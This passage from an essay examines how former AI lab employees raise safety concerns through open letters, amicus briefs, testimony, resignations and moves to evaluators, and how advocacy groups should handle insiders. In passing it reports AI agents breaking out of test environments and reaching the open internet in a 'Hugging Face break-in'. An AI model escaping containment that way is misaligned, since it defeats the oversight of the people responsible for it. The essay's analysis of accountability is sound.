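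- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protected trade secrets;
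- not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The last request went furthest. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. But they did not define when a process had failed, and a lab could fairly object that anyone who lost an internal argument might decide it had. A time limit for acting on a report, like the one in the EU's whistleblower rules, would have solved part of this problem.

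OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and that its staff could already use an anonymous hotline.

A joint letter suits people who still have jobs, because they can sign anonymously and without telling their own story. The Right to Warn letter contained nothing confidential, so its named signers mainly risked their standing with future employers. Labour law may also have protected OpenAI's current staff when they asked for changes to exit agreements. But six of the thirteen signers were anonymous, so outsiders couldn't ask them what they had seen, and the letter gave no specific example of a danger that a lab had hidden. That made it easy for a company to welcome the general idea and commit to very little.

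### The 2025 letter to two attorneys general

In April 2025 another group of former OpenAI staff wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI planned to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, and to end the nonprofit's control over it. The plan needed approval from both attorneys general, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. California's attorney general oversees charitable organisations in the state, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware.

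More than 30 people signed the letter, including nine former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates. Page Hedley, a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, drafted most of its 25 pages with Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

The signatories based their argument on OpenAI's charitable purpose, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit pursued that purpose by controlling the company, so they held that no sum of money could compensate it for losing control. OpenAI had said that its unusual structure made it harder to attract investment and staff, but the signatories answered that the founders had deliberately accepted those disadvantages. They added that the plan would take away the attorneys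 general's own power to protect the public. They asked the two officials to halt and investigate the restructuring, and to remove directors if the board turned out not to be independent enough.

The letter exposed its signers to little legal risk because it relied heavily on public statements by OpenAI's leaders. It also kept them separate from Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI over the same plan while running a competitor, xAI. California's attorney general had just refused to let Musk sue in the state's name, noting his personal and financial interests. Hinton, who signed, said he was glad of an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk".

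OpenAI responded that the nonprofit would be strengthened and that the new structure would resemble that of Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The letter's organisers pointed out that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed it worked at Anthropic. OpenAI had said nearly the same thing 12 days earlier about the people behind a court brief, some of whom did work there. A group that publishes a letter should expect the company to check where every signer works, and should list the signers' employers itself.

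Advocacy groups can provide former staff with lawyers and a drafting team, but they also bring the signers into their own disputes. OpenAI later subpoenaed the advocacy group Encode in the Musk case.

The same people tend to reappear. The two letters and the court brief name 19 current or former lab employees, not counting Hedley, and Hilton and Kokotajlo are on all three. Signing repeatedly is a sign of commitment, but a company can reasonably say that it keeps hearing from the same small group.

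### The brief in Musk v. OpenAI

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for permission to file an amicus brief, in which people outside a lawsuit offer the court information or argument. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, names all twelve, most of whom had worked on safety or policy. The former employees argued that OpenAI had recruited them with promises about its mission and its nonprofit control, and that its restructuring would break those promises.

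In his declaration, Todor Markov accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements. He also wrote that OpenAI had used its charter, which publicly commits the company to putting safety first and avoiding a dangerous race, as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. Markov told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. This makes his account more believable, despite his job at Anthropic. The other eleven do not appear to have said how much equity they held.

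Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected the twelve former employees' brief on 1 May, in a footnote to her ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues". On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so further evidence that they are true cannot help. She had accepted a brief from Encode a few months earlier, when Musk was seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to stop the restructuring. At that stage she had to consider the public interest, which was the main subject of Encode's brief. The former employees had written about meetings, memos and promises.

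So the twelve used the wrong procedure for what they knew. They got wide coverage, but some of it, including Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025), placed them on Musk's side. They wanted nonprofit control of AI but ended up supporting Musk, who had his own for-profit AI company.

### Former staff at the 2026 trial

Courts normally learn facts from witnesses, and at least one of the twelve seems to have testified. On 7 May 2026 Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, apparently the Rosemary Campbell named in the brief. She said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). At the end of 2024 she learned that the company was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, and she left because she saw no similar work elsewhere in the company. When OpenAI's lawyer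 asked her about the computing power that AI development needs, she agreed that commercial products required it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

Testimony from more senior people did more damage to Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Mira Murati's testimony that he told one person one thing and another the opposite. Natasha McCauley, who was on the board that dismissed him in 2023, said in a recorded deposition that its members doubted they could trust what he told them. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether business associates had called him a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

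The testimony also hurt Musk. One OpenAI employee said Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported.

None of this decided the case. On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. Musk said he would appeal.

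Testifying has two advantages over signing a letter. Courts give weight to sworn answers that have survived cross-examination, and a confidentiality agreement generally can't stop someone from answering truthfully under subpoena, although the company can ask the judge to hear sensitive details in private. However, witnesses don't choose the questions. Campbell was concerned that OpenAI had abandoned important safety work, but Musk's lawyers needed her evidence for a claim about a charity's money, and that claim failed because of a missed deadline.

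### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon put his case in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself, and that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported that he urged researchers to "call for different conditions". He suggested that labs might need to agree on a pace or accept a temporary ban on improving some capabilities.

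He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), but he did not accuse either of faking that work. He told Axios that this pressure could produce "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which then helped to justify pushing ahead.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026). Leike's resignation post in 2024 had 6.1 million and Sharma's in February 2026 had about 1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). One person can account for several views, but some reports treated Coxon's views as a count of people. For example, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026)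 said that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

This reach has several plausible explanations. Coxon told Wired it was mostly timing, because AI systems had recently broken out of their test environments, as Gizmodo reported. Lichtenberg pointed to growing public anger about data centres and to research on cascades, in which people come to believe a claim because they keep seeing it. A cascade can spread true and false claims equally well, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

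The replies mattered most to paddo. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, also backed Coxon. Lichtenberg and paddo both described Benton, who agreed too, as an Anthropic researcher, but he had already left, so slightly fewer current staff supported Coxon than their readers would have thought.

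Hubinger's reply confirmed that a senior person at Anthropic holds the fear Coxon described. It could not confirm that the fear is correct, and Hubinger gave his number as a personal estimate. The reply also did not show that executives hide what they think, since he stated his view openly while working there.

### The challenges to Coxon's account

Musk suggested that the affair was staged, and said he doubted that any post from a new account with so little activity had ever spread so far. Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, called the posts and the reactions choreographed. Neither offered evidence, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026). Musk owns X, and his AI company competes with Anthropic.

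Coxon did prepare the launch. He told CNN that he wrote the posts with a friend and asked other people to repost them, hoping they would go viral. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the posts appeared, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared them within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Companies launch products this way, and most campaigns release reports this way too. A few friends and a newspaper can't explain 169 million views, and planning has no bearing on whether the claims are true. Still, Coxon could have weakened the objection by saying in his first post that he had arranged press coverage. Critics also suggested links to groups that fund safety advocacy, but with much less evidence.

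Critics also dispute how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He says four months, which is itself a short time to judge a company. paddo, citing the Daily Caller, wrote that he started in July, which would make it about two months, and reported that some critics said six weeks. Nobody seems to have published a document that settles this.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology, challenged Coxon's conclusion. He agreed that the companies had been reckless, but said that governments could control them with ordinary tools such as legal liability and mandatory transparency. If another industry had caused something like the Hugging Face break-in, he said, people would have lost their jobs and might have faced prison. Benton answered that normal regulation would be great, but that AI might progress too fast for governments to organise in time. A resignation can't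 resolve this disagreement about how quickly AI will improve.

### Testimony to New York City Council

On 5 October, four weeks after resigning, Coxon testified before New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely. Coxon told the council that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet", according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Members were considering a "kill switch" to shut down rogue systems. Coxon said such tools might help in the short term but that the world needed to slow the development of frontier models.

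The hearing also made the labs answer questions in public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and Meta sent someone too. Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against SpaceX's AI unit, which had not complied. The signers of an open letter have no subpoena power. Members could also hear a former employee's claim and, on the same day, ask the head of Anthropic's red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, about it.

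Whether testimony is useful depends on what the legislature can do. A city council can set conditions on products used in the city, but it cannot slow the training of models in California. Menin's bills would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances and require outside validation of some systems before deployment. Coxon mainly asked for something the council had no power to grant. He would have been more useful on outside validation, because a person who had trained models could have told members what an outside tester would need to see.

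Congress has more power, and former staff have testified there as well. Saunders, who signed the Right to Warn letter, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let staff steal its most advanced models. Specific claims about a company's internal practices, like this one, are harder to make safely than general warnings. Protection for testimony also varies between legislatures, so anyone planning to testify should get legal advice first.

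### Joe Benton's move to METR

On 2 September, six days before Coxon's posts, Benton announced that he was leaving Anthropic and said the company had treated him well. He had meant to explain his decision later, but did so that week because Coxon resigned.

In his essay, Benton wrote that even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win. He thought the technical means could be built, but that companies lacked legal protection from antitrust claims if they agreed to hold back together. He also thought governments lacked the political will, and doubted they would find it while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening. In a post quoted by ANI (2026), he noted that the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in only because the AI agents had reached the open internet. He therefore wanted to show that independent checks on the companies can work.

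His reasoning is sound but incomplete. Letters and testimony mostly draw on what a person learned before leaving, which becomes outdated within months. An evaluator keeps learning, and METR can take its findings to the companies without a leak.

The weakness is that METR depends on the labs for access. Benton told NBC that everything the companies disclose about these risks is voluntary, and if a lab shut METR out, he would know less than he did as an employee. He may also find it awkward to assess work by former colleagues such as Hubinger, who used to manage him. METR does not appear to have said publicly whether he will help evaluate Anthropic. Barring him from those evaluations for a year or two would deal with the suspicion of bias for or against the company, but METR would lose the help of someone who knows where to look.

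Coxon may take a similar path. He said he was leaving the industry but told Wired he might write independent commentary or work for an auditor or a transparency agency.

### What each route changed

A company or legislature that makes a decision after a public letter may have made the same decision without it. The most useful evidence of the letter's effect is what the company or legislature was already doing and the reasons it gave for the decision.

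| Route | What followed | What was already happening |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October; SB 53 required anonymous internal channels from 2026 | OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism 12 days before the letter; a Californian bill with whistleblower protections had passed the state Senate |
| Letter to attorneys general, April 2025 | On 5 May OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control | Delaware was investigating, and California reportedly was too; more than 50 nonprofit leaders had petitioned California; Musk was suing |
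| Amicus brief, April 2025 | The judge refused it; Musk lost in 2026 | Musk was already making most of the same argument |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Amodei published an essay on pacing AI; New York City held a hearing | Labs had endorsed the July petition; OpenAI had slowed parts of its model development |
| Benton's move to METR | No company decision or law yet | METR was already testing the labs' internal models |

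The letter to the attorneys general is the public route most likely to have changed something. OpenAI said it had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The attorneys general probably mattered most, because they had the power to block the plan. But the letter probably helped too. Hedley and the other signatories sent it less than three weeks before OpenAI's statement, and they focused on control, the issue on which OpenAI changed its plan. The larger group of nonprofit leaders had focused on getting a fair price for the nonprofit's assets. Nobody outside those discussions can say how much the letter helped, and former employees were only some of its signatories.

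The signatories did not get everything they wanted. In October 2025 the attorneys general let OpenAI complete a revised restructuring, in which the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and holds about a quarter of its shares. The restructuring removed the limits on investors' profits, which the signatories had counted among the safeguards.

OpenAI had already backed down over its exit agreements when the Right to Warn letter came out, so the letter did not end them, though it often gets the credit. The letter may have had more influence on legislation. Its argument that people who report dangers need protection even when the danger breaks no law is the basis of Grassley's federal bill, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Saunders testify, became one of the bill's sponsors. That makes some influence likely, but Congress has not passed the bill. No lab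 appears to have accepted the letter's request to tolerate public disclosure of confidential information as a last resort.

Support from many employees does not guarantee success either. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former lab employees asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, but he vetoed it.

Coxon clearly changed what powerful people talked about. Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before, he wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He did not accept the temporary ban that Coxon had raised, but he did invite outside evaluators to watch Anthropic's progress, so paddo's conclusion that the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing" goes a little too far.

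According to Mint, Altman told OpenAI staff the same week that the company might consider slowing its most advanced work, perhaps together with other labs. He had already spoken to US officials about pacing, so Coxon may have affected the timing of his remarks more than their content. In Congress, Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to pause AI development before Coxon posted anything. If the council passed Menin's bills, they would be the clearest legal result of Coxon's resignation, though Menin would still deserve most of the credit.

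## How an outside group should receive an insider

An advocacy group can harm an insider before it publishes anything. If its staff ask to see documents on the first call, they may receive a trade secret, and the insider may break a contract in a way that no statute excuses. A careful group therefore first makes sure that the insider has an independent lawyer, and agrees with the insider on what each of them will do. It then sorts the information and verifies the part it can use. Before publishing, it discloses its own interests and the insider's, and afterwards it keeps helping the insider for as long as it promised.

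### Why the insider needs a separate lawyer

A lawyer on an advocacy group's staff works for the group, whose interests can differ from the insider's. The group may want to publish while the story is in the news, even if the insider would be safer waiting until after a share sale. If the lab sues, the group's best defence may be that the insider assured it the material was free to use. A lawyer could not make that argument for the group and also defend the insider.

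The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states follow in some form, limit what the group's lawyer can tell an insider who has no lawyer. If the insider's interests may conflict with the group's, Rule 4.3 bars the lawyer from giving any legal advice except to get a lawyer. Legal privilege also belongs to the client, which here is the group, so what an insider tells the group's lawyer may not be protected, or the group may be able to waive the protection without asking the insider.

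The group can pay for the insider's lawyer. Rule 1.8(f) allows this if the insider gives informed consent, the group doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgement, and the lawyer keeps the insider's information confidential, even from the group. If the group is already suing the lab, Rule 4.2 requires its lawyers to get consent from the lab's lawyers before discussing the case with certain current employees, such as those whose own conduct is at issue. The rule doesn't cover former employees.

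### What support organisations offer

A small group that cannot afford lawyers can send the insider to a support organisation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) helps staff at frontier labs, even before they have decided whether anything is wrong. Through its Third Opinion service, an employee anonymously asks a question that reveals nothing confidential. AIWI finds suitable independent experts and passes their answers back through an encrypted tool.

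AIWI gives the example of an invented employee, Tom, whose lab does not publish its test results. Tom is unsure whether this matters and doesn't want to reveal it. He uses his own computer and Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, and asks only whether his lab should publish its evaluations. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity and promises to do nothing without his consent.

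However, a question without specifics gets a general answer. An expert can tell Tom what labs ought to publish, but not whether his lab has hidden a dangerous result. If he is still worried, AIWI refers him to an organisation whose lawyers can hear the details under privilege. AIWI acknowledges that most of these organisations have no AI specialists, so it offers to bring its experts into the case. It also helps people look for money, and in November 2025 it listed three organisations that could help with legal costs.

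Psst, the nonprofit with the encrypted deposit, accepts information directly from workers. Its introduction for them, *Psst… do you work at a tech or AI company?*, offers free confidential legal advice and tells them to use a personal phone or computer. A worker can leave information in the *Psst Safe* and have it held until someone else reports a similar concern. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, saw this as a way to overcome the fear of being the first to come forward. A lawyer reads the deposits to find matches. Jennifer Gibson of Psst told TIME that she would like a secure language model to do this instead, so that nobody would see a deposit unless it matched another.

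Psst has accepted submissions since January 2025, according to CJR (2025). It is open to current and former technology workers anywhere. According to AIWI's *Psst.org*, it can also provide financial help case by case. Psst gives media advice too, so its work is closer to publicity than AIWI's question service is. Whistleblower Aid, an American nonprofit law firm, offers a more traditional service. It represented Frances Haugen, who took internal Facebook documents to the SEC and the press in 2021.

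A support organisation can do its job even if the insider decides to say nothing, whereas an advocacy group needs the lab or the law to change and so has a reason to prefer that the insider speaks. But support organisations also take public positions. In October 2026 Karl Koch, who runs AIWI, and Amber Scorah, a founder of Psst, joined the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner in criticising OpenAI for dismissing three safety researchers. Their article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so.

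Scorah had also criticised Anthropic. When the company asked 12 large companies and 40 other organisations to help it deal with the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, Scorah and Petras (2026) objected in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* that it had not invited any AI accountability organisations. A lab could quote these positions to portray the insider as part of a campaign, so the insider should hear about them at the start, even though they don't make either body's legal help less useful.

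### Agreeing on roles

An insider can be an anonymous source, a named signatory, an unpaid adviser, a spokesperson or an employee, and people often drift between these roles without noticing. A short written agreement should say which role applies, who approves quotations, whether the group may use the insider's name in fundraising, and how late the insider can withdraw. The insider's lawyer should read it first.

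The group should also promise not to ask for documents. If it asks a current employee to copy a file, the lab can accuse the group of inducing a breach of contract, and the group will find it harder to argue that it was a passive recipient. The group should not pay for information either, because payment makes it easy for the lab to attack the insider's motives.

An outside group should check an insider's own account and agree with them on what to say before issuing a statement in their support, because even friendly publicity can hurt their case. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, Shaunna Thomas, who runs the Guardrails Alliance super PAC, told Common Dreams that "deep insiders are sounding the alarm" and that OpenAI was punishing them. But Koch reported that the researchers' own defence was that their dealings with outside parties had stayed within their jobs. Publicly casting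 them as whistleblowers could make that defence harder to believe.

### A hypothetical intake of eight items

Suppose a researcher left a private lab in California two months ago. They signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-disparagement clause, and now want to help an American advocacy group. Their lawyer sends the group a one-line description of each of eight items and keeps all the documents.

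| Item | Class | What the group can do |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's view that managers treat safety as a public relations problem | Opinion | Publish it under the researcher's name, with the facts behind it |
| Two dates on the lab's website, showing that a model came out a month before its safety report | Published fact | Use it freely and cite the website |
| A meeting at which, the researcher remembers, an executive said a launch could not wait for a test | Probably confidential, with one witness | Wait for the lawyer's approval, then look for a second witness or a record |
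| An internal result showing that a model helped with a step in making a dangerous virus | Confidential and possibly dangerous | Leave it with the lawyer, who can take it to a regulator |
| A diagram of an unreleased model's design | Trade secret | Refuse it |
| The researcher's own exit agreement | Contract that may contain a secrecy clause | Publish the terms if the lawyer finds that the researcher may reveal them |
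| Messages from a colleague who is still at the lab and agrees with the researcher | Someone else's private words | Use nothing unless the colleague consents, after taking advice |
| An email from the lab's lawyers that a manager forwarded by mistake | Probably covered by the lab's legal privilege | Do not open it; let the researcher's lawyer decide what to do |

The opinion "Managers treat safety as public relations" carries some legal risk. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion can be defamatory if it implies a false fact. The opinion is safer next to the two published dates than next to a hint that the researcher knows of something worse.

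A confidentiality agreement usually covers information a person remembers as well as documents they take, so it probably covers what the researcher remembers from the meeting. The researcher could probably still say that they resigned because they thought testing was rushed, without describing what anyone said at the meeting.

The safety result is the hardest item to handle because the public has the most reason to want it. The group's legal position depends partly on how it got the result. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public matter, because he had played no part in the recording. A group that received the result in an anonymous envelope could cite that case, although the Court declined to decide whether the protection extends to trade secrets. The argument would be much weaker if the group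 had asked for the result.

Even if the group were allowed to publish, it would still have to decide what to include. The public might need to know that the model failed a test, when it failed and whether the lab released it anyway, but nobody outside needs to know the biological step that the model got right. If the lawyer takes the result to the California Attorney General, the group can wait and later report whatever becomes public.

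The group has nothing to gain from the model design, and keeping it would expose the group to a trade-secret claim and make its computers worth breaking into. If a design diagram arrives without warning, staff should stop reading, make no copies and call the group's own lawyer. They should not delete it without the lawyer's advice, because deleting a file when a lawsuit is likely can count as destroying evidence.

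### Verification and *The OpenAI Files*

For each claim that remains after the sorting, the group should ask how the insider knows it. An engineer who ran a test can describe it, while one who heard about it from a colleague can only repeat what the colleague said. Two people who heard the same rumour count as one source. The group should also check when the insider worked at the lab and on what.

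An outside group can do much without a leak. In June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, two watchdog groups, published *The OpenAI Files*, a website that collects concerns about OpenAI's restructuring, leadership, safety practices and conflicts of interest. They drew on court documents, company statements, news reports and the public remarks of former staff. For example, they compared OpenAI's original limit on investors' profits, which was 100 times the money invested for its first backers, with its later plan to remove the limit. Readers can check that comparison without having to trust the groups.

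The site also relies on testimony, some of it better sourced than the rest. Leike's criticism of OpenAI comes from his own public posts. The site repeats a reported remark by Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, that Altman should not be the person in control of highly capable AI. That remark became public through a journalist, so readers have to trust the journalist and whoever the journalist spoke to. Saying how the remark became public lets readers give it less weight if they want to.

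A project can cite its sources accurately and still be one-sided. The two groups chose the material because it was critical, and such a project has little reason to include former employees who were happy at OpenAI. The groups did declare that they had taken no money or help from OpenAI's competitors. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, later signed a statement against Anthropic too, so he at least does not seem to be working for that competitor.

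### Shared funders, friends and rivals

When readers can't check a claim themselves, they need to know who pays the group making it and what the insider owns. *Follow the Power*, in the partisan newsletter amuseonx, makes the most detailed case against the groups' independence. It starts with the people who shared Coxon's resignation posts within minutes, including Kokotajlo and a lawyer from Encode, then turns to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn. In 2025 the fund recommended $516,000 for Encode, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

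Tallinn also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, took part. So some of Anthropic's early investors also fund its critics. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post.

The argument is strongest without any claim that the groups follow secret instructions. Funders choose groups that already agree with them, and the groups hire from the same circles. An insider who is thinking of resigning asks friends in those circles for advice. When five such groups endorse a resignation, the public hears five endorsements that may reflect only one judgement. Some of these ties are public. On its website, for example, AIWI thanks both Gibson of Psst and William Saunders, one of OpenAI's best-known former employees.

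OpenAI has also raised the possibility that rivals fund its critics. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said critical groups kept avoiding questions about who funds them and whether their backers own shares in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The groups denied ties to Musk or Meta. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said her organisation wanted OpenAI's mission to succeed and called any other suggestion "false and a distraction".

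The groups have good replies to the rest of the case. Tallinn's shares would probably be worth more if nobody attacked Anthropic, so his grants don't look like an attempt to protect his investment. The AI Policy Institute is separate from, though apparently related to, the AI Policy Network, where one of the people who shared Coxon's posts worked. Former staff don't all share one ideology. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction pushes aside harms that exist now, such as military AI.

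Mowshowitz goes further and dismisses the whole line of attack in *AI #189*, describing it as an ad hominem campaign against anyone connected with AI safety. He is right about claims that readers can check. If Encode quotes a law accurately, it doesn't matter who paid for the work. But when a group asks readers to believe its account of a private meeting, its funding and friendships are relevant to whether they should.

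American nonprofits must make their tax returns public, but these usually don't name donors, so the funder's own list of grants is often more useful for finding out who funds a group. The Tech Worker Handbook names its funder, Omidyar Network, on its website. Groups can fairly object that naming donors exposes the donors to pressure. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), when it refused to let the state force the NAACP to hand over its membership list. A group that keeps a donor anonymous can still say whether the donor owns shares in any AI lab.

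### The same test for labs and shareholders

The three grants in the newsletter come to about $4.2 million. Leading the Future, the super PAC Brockman has supported, had raised more than $100 million, or about 24 times as much. The sums aren't directly comparable, because the grants pay for research as well as advocacy, while the super PAC exists to influence elections. Still, anyone who thinks $516,000 compromises Encode should be at least as suspicious of a politician who benefits from the super PAC's spending.

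Anthropic's support for regulation needs the same scrutiny. Wiblin criticised the company for privately circulating a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Secretary could seek an order to stop a developer from training a dangerous model. The secretary would have to go to a single court in Washington, and each order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring safety plans or independent evaluations. Wiblin accepted that Anthropic had reason to fear giving broad powers to a hostile administration. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the part on state law. Wiblin has ties too, since his employer, 80,000 Hours, has long relied on the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

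Labs may benefit from warning about their own products. According to the Los Angeles Times, experts told the Associated Press that such warnings could help Anthropic and OpenAI shape regulation and appeal to investors before going public. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training its most advanced models, which is harder to explain as marketing because a pause is costly.

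Former employees who own shares in a lab can have more at stake financially than any advocacy group, and enough to affect their judgement. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. If the total includes the seven founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million.

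How a financial interest might bias an insider depends on which company they are talking about. When Coxon criticised Anthropic, for instance, he held shares in its competitor OpenAI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler also co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. A reader weighing his remark would want to know whether he still owns OpenAI shares.

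A group can deal with most of this in a few lines at the end of a publication. Those lines should list the group's largest funders, any shares its staff or the insider hold in an AI company, and any paid or advisory role with a competitor. Broad bands, such as "more than $1 million", would tell readers enough without disclosing exact amounts.

### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a broad coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself, the technology it warns about, while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

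The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement, as *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported the next day. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said only that it had "joined" a coalition in signing. Six days later its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), said that CAIS had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. The statement's website names no organiser, though its contact addresses belong to CAIS. It should have named CAIS so that visitors did not have to work this out.

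The first-day list of roughly 90 people identifies no one as a former Anthropic employee and only Gretchen Krueger as a former OpenAI researcher. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, is listed only under his new role at an organisation called Resolution. Coxon, who spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters the next day, is not on the list. Former Anthropic staff may be among the hundreds who signed later.

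The coalition did not need inside information, because its charges concern public conduct. CAIS cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause on its own if necessary, its lobbying on safety bills, and its pitch to investors that self-improving AI gives it an advantage. Outsiders can check all of these. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, who signed, on what Anthropic's leaders do "in private", a claim that is harder to test.

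The website gives each signatory's title, so readers can see that Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor. But people who sign through the site enter only a name, email address, title and affiliation, and aren't asked about shares. Dan Hendrycks is listed only as the head of CAIS. TechCrunch described him as a safety adviser to xAI in 2025, when the company released Grok 4. He has said in the past that he takes a symbolic $1 salary from xAI and owns none of its shares, which removes most of the financial conflict. If he still advised xAI in November 2026, the website should have mentioned it.

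CAIS has also received money from people with an interest in Anthropic's success. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave it roughly $9 million in 2022 and 2023. That weakens any theory that the statement served its funders' investments, but readers can't learn this from the website because it has no funding information.

In *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Dellinger (2026) described the text as vague enough for almost anyone to sign. The signatories included people who want AI built as fast as possible and people who want to stop it, so their agreement is evidence of little besides distrust in Anthropic. The organisers wrote that they picked Anthropic because, although its rivals were in the same race, only Anthropic presented itself as an AI safety company.

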